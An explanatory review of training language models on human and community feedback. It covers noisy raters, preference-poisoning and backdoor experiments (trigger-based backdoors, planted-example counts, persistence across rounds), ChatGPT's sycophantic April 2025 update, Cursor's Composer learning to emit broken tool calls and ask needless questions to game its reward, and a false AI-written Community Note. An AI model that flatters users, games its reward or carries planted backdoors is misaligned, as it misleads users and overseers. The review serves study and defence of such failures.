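Erskine and colleagues, whose reliability-weighting method appeared in the first section, used four simulated trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Each trainer gave an expert program's verdict at that rate and a wrong one otherwise. Their feedback helped in the blood-glucose task even though they were right only 65% of the time on average. A virtual adult's glucose stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 89% with feedback on the actions the learner was least sure about. For a virtual child, the figures were 37%, 50% and 54%.

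A separate test on a small version of Pac-Man measured the effect of misjudging how reliable the trainers are. One learner always assumed that feedback was right 80% of the time, while the true figure was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. It did poorly whenever the assumption was wrong. Another learner estimated the figure as it went along and did well at all four levels. Even feedback that is right only 20% of the time is useful if the learner reverses it.

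These experiments don't yield a single error rate at which training breaks down. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, the simulated robots failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the errors were always in the clearest comparisons. A learner can tolerate a higher rate if the errors are independent and it knows how common they are.

The difference is easy to see in the formula that Erskine's team started from. If the learner believes that trainers are right 80% of the time, each verdict of "right" multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Take a bad action that receives ten verdicts:

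| Trainers' errors | "Wrong" verdicts | "Right" verdicts | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 20% of verdicts | 8 | 2 | about 4,000 to 1 against the action |
| Shared, on this action | 0 | 10 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for the action |

Trainers who all misjudge the same one in five actions are 80% accurate overall, as are trainers who make one in five judgments wrong at random. Repeated feedback corrects the errors if they are independent, but if the trainers share them, it makes the learner almost certain of the wrong action. Estimating the trainers' reliability makes this problem worse, as it did for the raters who had learned from the same faulty textbook.

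The simulated learners also received the game's own score, or its equivalent in the glucose task, which the trainers couldn't influence. With enough experience, they could learn from that score that a popular action was a bad one. Chatbots usually have no second source of feedback to check ratings against.

Experiments with real people sometimes collect reasons as well as verdicts. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked users to compare short clips of a simulated racing car and say whether safety explained their choice. A choice with a safety reason could count as a target of 100% for the preferred clip, and an ordinary choice as 75%. If a reward model starts out undecided at 50%, a choice with a safety reason therefore pushes it twice as hard as an ordinary one. Such reasons significantly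 improved safety in some of the tests. But a mistaken safety reason would also push twice as hard, so if many users misread the same situation, their shared error would get the extra weight.

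## Experiments with deliberately false feedback

Poisoning means deliberately supplying false feedback in order to change a model. Researchers who plant such feedback know which ratings are false, but they rarely know this about ratings from real raters. Their experiments test whether a small group whose feedback pushes the model in one direction can outweigh a much larger group whose feedback concerns other things.

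Honest users may outnumber attackers overall and still fail to correct a false statement that few of them rate. Suppose 100 attackers prefer a false statement about an obscure subject to the true one, and 25 honest users prefer the true one. In a Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap in reward is $\log(100/25)$, or about 1.39, so the reward model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer the false statement. Another 10,000 honest comparisons about recipes and spreadsheets can affect this result only through shared parameters. If 400 honest users had compared the two statements, the prediction would have been 20%.

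### Teaching a false claim through ratings

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) can do only what an ordinary user can, which is write prompts and rate the responses. The attacker can't write the responses or access the training code.

Such an attacker can reward only what the model produces. The researchers therefore used prompts that made the model sometimes give a false statement and sometimes a true one, and they rated the false one up and the true one down. The responses had to vary because, as in the Canberra example, identical responses would have produced no update.

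Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and the team checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 training examples, a tenth were planted and the rest came from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The training method, KTO, learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses and includes a term that pulls the trained model towards a reference model.

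One planted claim was that a made-up animal really exists. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's conversations had also contained the ordinary question about the animal. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model had stopped rejecting the claim in both cases but clearly favoured it only when that question was included.

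The same amount of planted feedback led the model to choose false financial headlines 81% of the time and insecure code 53% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only that kind of test would have missed the attack.

### Why 100 examples had an effect among 10,000

For the financial headlines, Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of planted and ordinary feedback. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time without planted examples and 73% of the time with 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones.

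They hypothesize that the planted examples all push the parameters in one direction, like the shared errors in the theory section, while most ordinary feedback pushes at right angles to it. Suppose each planted example raises the preference for the false headline by 1 unit, and each ordinary example moves it up or down by 0.05 at random. Then 100 planted examples raise it by 100 units, while 10,000 ordinary ones typically move it by only about $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$ units in either direction.

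Adding ordinary examples dilutes the planted ones within each update, but it also increases the number of updates. The study's standard settings used 33 examples per update and went through the data once, so every planted example was still used. With 10,100 examples, this makes about 306 updates, and roughly one in three contains a planted example. If the developer had fixed the number of updates in advance and drawn examples at random, adding ordinary data would have reduced the number of planted examples used in training.

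### Where the attack was weak

A two-option question shows the model the false statement. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the false facts and headlines mostly didn't appear in the answers. The model kept giving its original kind of answer with up to 5,000 training examples and up to 40% of them planted. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them planted, 16% of the answers contained the false content, but an attacker could rarely supply half of a product's feedback.

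The attack seems to be difficult because what the model learns from the attacker's contrived conversations doesn't carry over easily to ordinary ones. When the researchers put false answers to ordinary questions directly into the training data and marked them as approved, the false claims appeared in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach a model a false claim, but an attacker who can only write prompts and rate responses has much less control over what the model learns.

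Insecure code was an exception. With 200 planted examples out of 2,000, the security flaw appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, developers should worry more about planted feedback that encourages a bad habit than about feedback that introduces an invented animal.

The effect was also much weaker under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. With the same planted content, the paper reports 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones. It is unclear from the wording whether the 11% is a rate or an increase, but either way it is far below the 51% and 65% under KTO. The paper nevertheless calls the two methods' results comparable. The results show some effect under DPO, but they don't support the claim that the choice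 of method makes little difference.

Finally, both models were small, and the researchers trained them offline in a single round. The altered model never went back to users, so honest users could not reject the false claim and the attacker could not build on a partial success.

### Planted feedback over several rounds

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker more power by letting them supply the text of the responses as well as the preferences. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for example, added 2,000 planted comparisons to an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, where they made up 4.6% of the pairs.

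Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied code assistants that learn from users' corrections, a setting in which ordinary users do supply text. They built a local system around a code model with 350 million parameters and trained it in five rounds. They planted corrections to create three *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. One backdoor produced insecure code, another an advertisement, and the third the name of a fake software library.

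When the researchers planted nine examples among about 85,000 in the last round, the three behaviours appeared in 69%, 21% and 29% of prompts with the trigger. (Each round made five passes through its data, so the model saw each planted example five times.)

They also tested whether later training would repair the damage. They planted examples only in the first round, then trained on four rounds of clean data. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared after the planted round and after the last clean round.

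| Planted share of first round | Insecure code | Advertisement | Fake library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 79% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% → 3% | 91% → 0.3% | 99% → 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.9% → 96% | 100% → 31% | 99.7% → 92% |

Clean rounds erased the smaller attacks, but two of the three largest survived almost intact. Planting new examples in the fifth round restored the behaviours, so an attacker could maintain a backdoor by repeating the attack. The training method may also have helped the backdoors last. It replays some old examples and protects important parameters to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, and it has no way to exempt the planted examples.

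The clean data came from public code and didn't depend on the model's behaviour. In a product, a programmer who saw the insecure suggestion might correct it, and that correction would be feedback on the planted behaviour itself. The experiment therefore tests whether unrelated training makes a model forget the planted behaviour, but not whether users would notice and correct it.

### Does the number or the proportion matter?

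Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of this question. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Planting 100 documents wasn't enough at any size, but 250 worked at every size. The effect of the 250 documents was similar across sizes, although their share of the training text fell by a factor of about 20, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

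The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing models. Making a backdoor work more than 80% of the time in GPT-3.5-turbo took between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a formula fitted to their results implies that the number needed for 80% success rises only from about 30 to about 34 as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

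These results agree with the main experiment in *LLM Hypnosis*, but a trigger especially favours the attacker because honest examples don't contain it and so never contradict the planted ones. If the planted preference were about something ordinary users see every day, they would also give honest feedback on it, and the attack's success would depend partly on what proportion of the feedback on that subject was planted.

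The number of planted examples required also depends on how the model is trained. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its initial value. Clean examples mixed in with the planted ones had little effect, but a long run of clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate of a backdoor in the Llama model close to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked faster, and about 100 of them reduced the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

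*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker may need to add a large set of false preferences to mislead offline RLHF. This need not contradict the findings that a small number is enough, because the number depends on what the attacker wants to change and how much honest data bears on it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to a model. They corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of $\varepsilon$. However, they trained the models they compared on equal amounts of text, so the number of corrupted examples rose with the proportion, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

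#### When more clean data makes it worse

Clean data can strengthen a planted effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on outdated bird names, which can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. In every planted example, the user had the same name. When the models were trained on 600 planted examples alone, at most 10% of replies to that user read as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised this share to 72% for Qwen3-8B, while replies to other users rarely changed.

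The likely explanation is that the planted examples alone don't show whether the user's name or the bird question triggers an old-fashioned reply, because the two always occur together. The clean examples contain the question without the old-fashioned names, which leaves the user's name as the best explanation. Unrelated clean data didn't have this effect in the German-language experiments. The number of planted examples still mattered. For another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate was 77% with 600 planted examples and 8% with 100 in a dataset of the same size.

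These were training examples written in advance, not ratings from users. But attackers' conversations could also share a feature that honest conversations lack. If they did, a developer who tested a suspicious batch of feedback on its own could underestimate its effect.

### False clicks on search results

In web search, honest and false feedback are often both about which results are relevant. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated ten organisations, such as hospitals, that train a shared search engine without sharing their users' data. In each round, every organisation updates its own copy of the ranking model using clicks from five searches. A server averages the copies' parameters and sends the averaged model back, and users then click on results from that model. The experiments ran for 10,000 rounds.

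Between one and four of the ten organisations were malicious. Their simulated users clicked on irrelevant results and ignored relevant ones. The rankings became worse as the number of malicious organisations rose. Two were enough to do significant damage when honest users clicked somewhat carelessly, but more were needed when honest users clicked only on relevant results.

### A robust aggregation rule, step by step

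One extreme contribution can move a plain average a long way. Robust aggregation rules limit that influence. One of them, *Krum*, picks the contribution closest to its neighbours. Suppose five organisations each send a single parameter. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9, and the fifth is an attacker that sends −3.0.

1. The server measures the distance between every pair of values.
2. For each value, it adds up the distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of organisations and $m$ is the number presumed malicious. With $n=5$ and $m=1$, it uses two neighbours.
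3. The totals are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.3 for the honest values and 8.2 for the attacker's.
4. The server adopts the value with the smallest total, which is 1.2, and discards the others.

The honest organisations' average is 1.35. The attacker would have dragged a plain average down to 0.48, so Krum does much better here.

If nobody is attacking and the fifth organisation honestly sends 2.6 because its users have different needs, the average is 1.6, but Krum still selects 1.2. It discards four honest contributions, including everything the fifth organisation learned about its users.

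In Wang and Zuccon's experiments, Krum and a rule that takes the median of each parameter both produced worse rankings than plain averaging when there were no attackers. Krum usually did more harm than good with one malicious organisation in ten. It helped in most settings with two or more, although the rules often failed when honest users' clicks were very noisy. The researchers suggest using such rules only during an attack, which would require a reliable way to detect one.

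Even these results may be optimistic, because the rules used the true number of attackers for $m$, which a real operator wouldn't know. Malicious organisations also did more damage when they skipped the false clicks and instead sent parameters designed to get past a particular rule.

### Unusual raters and wrong content

Krum screens for unusual contributors, as reliability weighting does. Sun and colleagues suggest a related defence for code assistants: excluding feedback from suspicious accounts. This could stop one user from submitting hundreds of similar ratings, but an attacker who spreads the ratings over accounts that otherwise behave normally is harder to stop. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts could be enough for such an attack in a system with 100,000 contributing users, if every account supplies the same amount of feedback.

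Other defences look for unusual patterns in the feedback itself. Sun and colleagues tried three such filters on their planted corrections, and none worked. For the insecure-code backdoor, one filter flagged 44% of the planted examples and 45% of the honest ones, no better than discarding feedback at random. With no attack, two of the three filters would have discarded 35% and 46% of the honest feedback.

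*TraceGuard* (2026), a newer filter for multimodal training data, adjusts how much it removes. When a quarter of the data were planted, it caught every planted example in one type of attack but also removed a third of the clean examples. It can miss small planted sets, which is a serious weakness if a hundred examples are enough for an attack to succeed.

None of these methods can catch an honest but wrong majority. Suppose the correct value in the Krum example was −3.0, and the other four organisations had all made the same mistake. Krum would choose 1.2 and reject the only organisation that was right. The plain average, 0.48, would have been closer to the correct value. Wang and Zuccon didn't test this case, but it follows from Krum's rule. A filter for unusual content would also miss a mistake that most people make, because it would look typical.

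As with the votes on mathematics problems, only information from outside the vote can reveal such a mistake. For example, a security scanner can flag unsafe code even if many programmers accepted it. Such checks don't depend on why someone gave the wrong rating, so they work equally well on honest and malicious feedback.

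## Evidence from systems updated while in use

Cobot was an early program that learned from the feedback of a whole community. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based chat world, and in 2000 its developers let it start acting without being asked. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could respond with a "reward" or "punish" command. The program also counted gestures that users already made to one another, such as a hug or a spank, but gave them less weight. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months, about one for every 20 actions. Some of this feedback was credited to the wrong action, because users also rewarded Cobot for ordinary replies and the program applied those rewards to the last action it had chosen.

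Most of Cobot's feedback came from a few people. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one gave it 594 times, or 19% of the total. The developers had expected this, so they trained a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. The most active user loved "roll calls", a word game in which people echo a shared opinion, and that user's policy chose them 99% of the time. When that user left, Cobot went back to a more even mixture of actions. If everyone had shared a single policy, this user's taste could have shaped what all the others saw.

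Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even though it learned the preferences of its most active trainers. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to people growing bored with actions they had once enjoyed and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. When satisfied users stop giving feedback, the aggregate can be wrong even if every rating is honest. Suppose 90 of 100 users like a behaviour but only three of them say so, while five of the other ten complain. The feedback is then 5 to 3 against the behaviour.

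### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The withdrawn ChatGPT update mentioned earlier changed GPT-4o, then a main model in the product. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights determine what the model learns. The April update added a reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

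A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 lower for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it. One change adds 0.2 to the reward for agreeing, and another adds 0.15. With either change alone, correcting still earns more, so a developer who tests them separately will see the model agree less after training. With both, agreeing earns 0.05 more, which at $\tau = 0.1$ raises the odds of agreement by about 65%.

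OpenAI says that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses and that they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This fits the formal account of sycophancy and the evidence that raters tend to prefer agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account does not compare the update with the same update trained without the ratings, which would be needed to measure their separate effect. The memory feature may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

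The account also covers only one update. OpenAI doesn't describe further training on ratings of the sycophantic version, so the episode can't show whether repeated updates would have amplified or corrected the error.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through its usual test sets and safety checks, and experienced staff talked to it. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results.

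The model generally did well on the test sets, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

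The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar information. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will push the model towards flattery, and their ratings in the A/B test will then make the result look like an improvement. The testers' impressions were vague but didn't depend on user ratings.

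#### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This reduced some of the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do while keeping the service stable.

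User feedback therefore probably helped cause the problem and also helped reveal it. Both are possible because a person reading complaints can notice a pattern that doesn't show up in an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't specify which kind of feedback alerted its staff.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The commitment to block releases matters most here because the April release lacked a judgement that could overrule the users' ratings.

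### Composer and its rewards

Cursor releases new versions of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then uses these rewards to adjust the model's parameters and runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

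Jackson and colleagues at Cursor train on real sessions as well as simulated ones because, they explain, a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. The reward from real sessions is noisy, so each update needs a large batch for the model to make progress. As the theory section explained, a large batch averages out independent errors but not errors in the same direction.

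The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among users of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. It reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures for its own product without giving sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of sessions had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to 9.7%, and a fall of 3.13 points would bring it to 6.9%. The first two measures also come from the kind of user behaviour that Cursor uses for training, so they are weak evidence about mistakes that users don't notice.

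#### Broken tool calls

Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests that must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example in effect scores 0. If the model has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, so the model has an incentive to make a broken call, which is discarded. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this simple scheme, a broken call would then score −1, and an honest attempt could never score lower.

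#### Needless questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favoring more of them, however many Composer asked. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

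Asking questions instead of making risky edits can also make a product look better. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90% of the edits for the easy requests and 40% of those for the risky ones, for a total of 80 edits out of 100. If the model answers every risky request with a question, they keep 72 edits out of 80. The share kept rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Developers should therefore track the number of edits as well as the share that users keep. Cursor corrected this behaviour, and there is no evidence that it produced the gain in the A/B test.

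In both cases the error came from how Cursor turned users' behaviour into a reward, and it could have occurred even if users had judged every response correctly. Better raters or a more robust way of averaging their ratings wouldn't have helped.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with such tricks, because they need their work done, whereas a simulation gives a cheating model a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The reward did not capture what users wanted in either of their examples. With the broken calls, Cursor's own filter discarded the cases in which users had most reason to be dissatisfied.

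### How Community Notes combines ratings

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Community Notes, as the program is now called, began in 2021 as Birdwatch. It shows a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring rule, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

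$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The parts have these meanings:

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is how much more generous this user is than others.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ describe the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- $i_n$ is what remains for the note itself. The algorithm uses it as the helpfulness score.

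The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, without being given anyone's political views. On X, the inferred viewpoints closely match the divide between left and right.

To see how this differs from an ordinary average, suppose that 80% of the raters have $f_u = 1$ and the rest have $f_u = -1$, that $\mu = 0.4$, and that no rater is unusually generous or strict.

| | Average rating from the larger side | Average rating from the smaller side | Overall average | Score $i_n$ |
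|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Broadly liked note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The partisan note has the higher average, but the formula gives it a viewpoint of $f_n = 0.45$ to account for the gap between the two sides, which leaves only 0.15 for its score. The broadly liked note has no viewpoint to subtract, so it ranks higher.

The full algorithm also includes a penalty that pulls each score towards zero. In a simplified version with all other terms fixed, a note whose $n$ ratings average $d$ above the prediction gets a score of $nd/(n+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $d = 0.4$ and an illustrative $\lambda = 10$, the score is 0.13 after five ratings and 0.36 after 100. The penalty reduces the effect of sampling variation, but it also delays good notes with few ratings.

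#### Errors that both sides share

The rule discounts errors that divide raters along the viewpoint it has inferred, but not errors that both sides make. Agreement between opponents is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between allies only if the opponents don't share the mistake. If a note gives Sydney as Australia's capital and both sides rate it 0.9 on average, its score is 0.5, the highest in the example.

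Community Notes is also vulnerable to organised groups. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes a note that corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against the note, which lost its status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 more such appeals by that channel and one other.

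### Training a model on the ratings

Since September 2025, automated accounts have also written notes. Developers connect their own programs to X to propose notes on posts that enough users have flagged. X labels these notes as AI-written, and people rate them under the same rules as any other note.

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose to use the ratings to train the models that write the notes. They call this *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. It would work as follows:

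1. The developer trains a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note.
2. The model writes a new note, and the reward model simulates ratings from a varied group of users.
3. The scoring formula turns the simulated ratings into an expected $i_n$.
4. That score becomes the reward for updating the note-writing model.

An ordinary reward model pools people's preferences without recording who holds them. This design avoids that problem by keeping the viewpoints separate until the third step, but the training would still reward anything that appeals to both sides, whether or not it makes the note more accurate. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also expect a simple version to produce bland, uniform notes, and suggest an extra reward for notes that try a new approach.

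#### Whether anyone does this

The proposal doesn't include a trained model, and later descriptions of AI note writers don't show that anyone has updated a model's parameters this way.

BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes X's guide for developers as saying that human ratings "can then help AIs learn". In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, drafts a note and people rate it or suggest changes. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, called this "continuous learning from community feedback" in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). But the process he describes revises the text of a note, which a program can do by reading the suggestions, without any change to its parameters.

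Collaborative Notes would provide enough feedback to train on. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) covers three months in which 10,600 posts received 19,146 versions of notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 20 pieces of feedback per post.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model whose training goes by the same name but uses citations of scientific papers as the community's feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a paper on X's own tools, emphasises that human contributors still decide which notes X shows the public, whoever writes them. Those decisions need not change any model.

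Developers could still train their bots privately on X's published ratings, which anyone can download. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that X can't see how developers build their bots. Some developers adjust their bots by hand in response to feedback. One found that his first version produced too many poor notes, so he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions. Such changes also form a loop between raters and notes, but a person decides what to learn from each round.

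Community Notes is useful evidence about an aggregation rule and about how people rate AI-written text. It doesn't yet show what happens when the rule's output repeatedly changes a model's parameters.

### How raters judge AI-written notes

Two evaluations with data from 2025 and 2026 appear to conflict on whether AI notes do better than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested only their own AI writer for three months and compared it with people who wrote notes on the same posts.

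| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written notes | 31,464 | 1,614 |
| Human-written notes | 392,451 | 1,332 |
| AI notes displayed | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes displayed | 8.9% | 18.0% |

The first comparison mixes different kinds of posts. Human writers do a lot of work that AI writers mostly avoid, such as flagging cryptocurrency spam. They can also write notes on posts that aren't misleading, which AI writers can't do. AI writers only receive posts that enough users have flagged, so notes on those posts may be more likely to get attention.

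The second comparison controls better for differences between posts, but it gives human writers a head start. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring penalty holds back notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker adjusted for this by recalculating the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. They were also displayed a little more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate analysis of all 108,169 ratings, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters showed a similar preference, but for right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01.

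R Street Institute also reports a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a final verdict. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes, but only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had received a verdict. It excludes notes that the algorithm held back because their support came mainly from one side. R Street Institute estimates that 7,040 AI notes simply lacked ratings and that about 6,200 of them would succeed if people rated them. This estimate assumes that the unrated notes are as good as those that raters chose to judge.

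#### Helpful and accurate

Neither evaluation measured how many notes were true. Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, which suggest why they preferred the AI notes. The table gives the average shares from Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts. The first row covers ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the other rows cover "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
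|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters found the AI notes better sourced and more neutral than the human ones, but called them incorrect about as often (the small difference in the last row isn't statistically significant). Even that row shows only the raters' opinions, and they may have missed errors or rejected true statements.

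Li and Bakker looked up the websites cited in the notes in an outside database that rates news outlets for factual reporting. The AI writer's sources scored somewhat higher than the human writers' sources, 3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the database covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human writers' links, and a note can misreport a reliable source.

Raters can also reasonably call an accurate note unhelpful. R Street Institute describes this happening to AI notes that correctly identified where a meme came from or where a politician was, but missed that the post was a joke or was about something else. A helpfulness score therefore combines accuracy with relevance, tone and presentation, and a developer who trains on it can't tell which of these has improved when the score rises.

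Suppose one proposed note in ten is false, and X displays 20% of the true notes and 5% of the false ones. It then displays 18.5% of all notes, and about 3% of those are false. If training on ratings makes the false notes as convincing as the true ones, the share of notes displayed rises to 20%, which looks like progress, but 10% of the displayed notes are now false. To detect this increase in false notes, the operator would need fact-checkers to examine a random sample of displayed notes without seeing the ratings.

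#### More AI notes and fewer human writers

The loop could also change who takes part. AI writers produced 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. They wrote about 23% of the notes rated helpful in early February, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

Li and colleagues warned that people might lose interest if AI notes became dominant. Indicator has since reported that fewer people write notes each month and that fewer newcomers return to write another. R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable, at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 a month. Both findings can be true if the remaining writers each write more notes. The decline in writers may have causes other than AI notes, and neither finding shows that raters are leaving. If raters did leave, the score would increasingly reflect the views of those who stayed.

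### A false note that nobody approved

In October 2025, people shared videos of the No Kings protests in the United States, including a clip from the broadcaster MSNBC that showed a large crowd in Boston. An AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that the clip dated from 2017.

This was false. CJR reports that both the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, traced the video to the October protest. The note was still a draft, visible only to some users, and the rating system never approved it. Screenshots of it spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually posted a correction.

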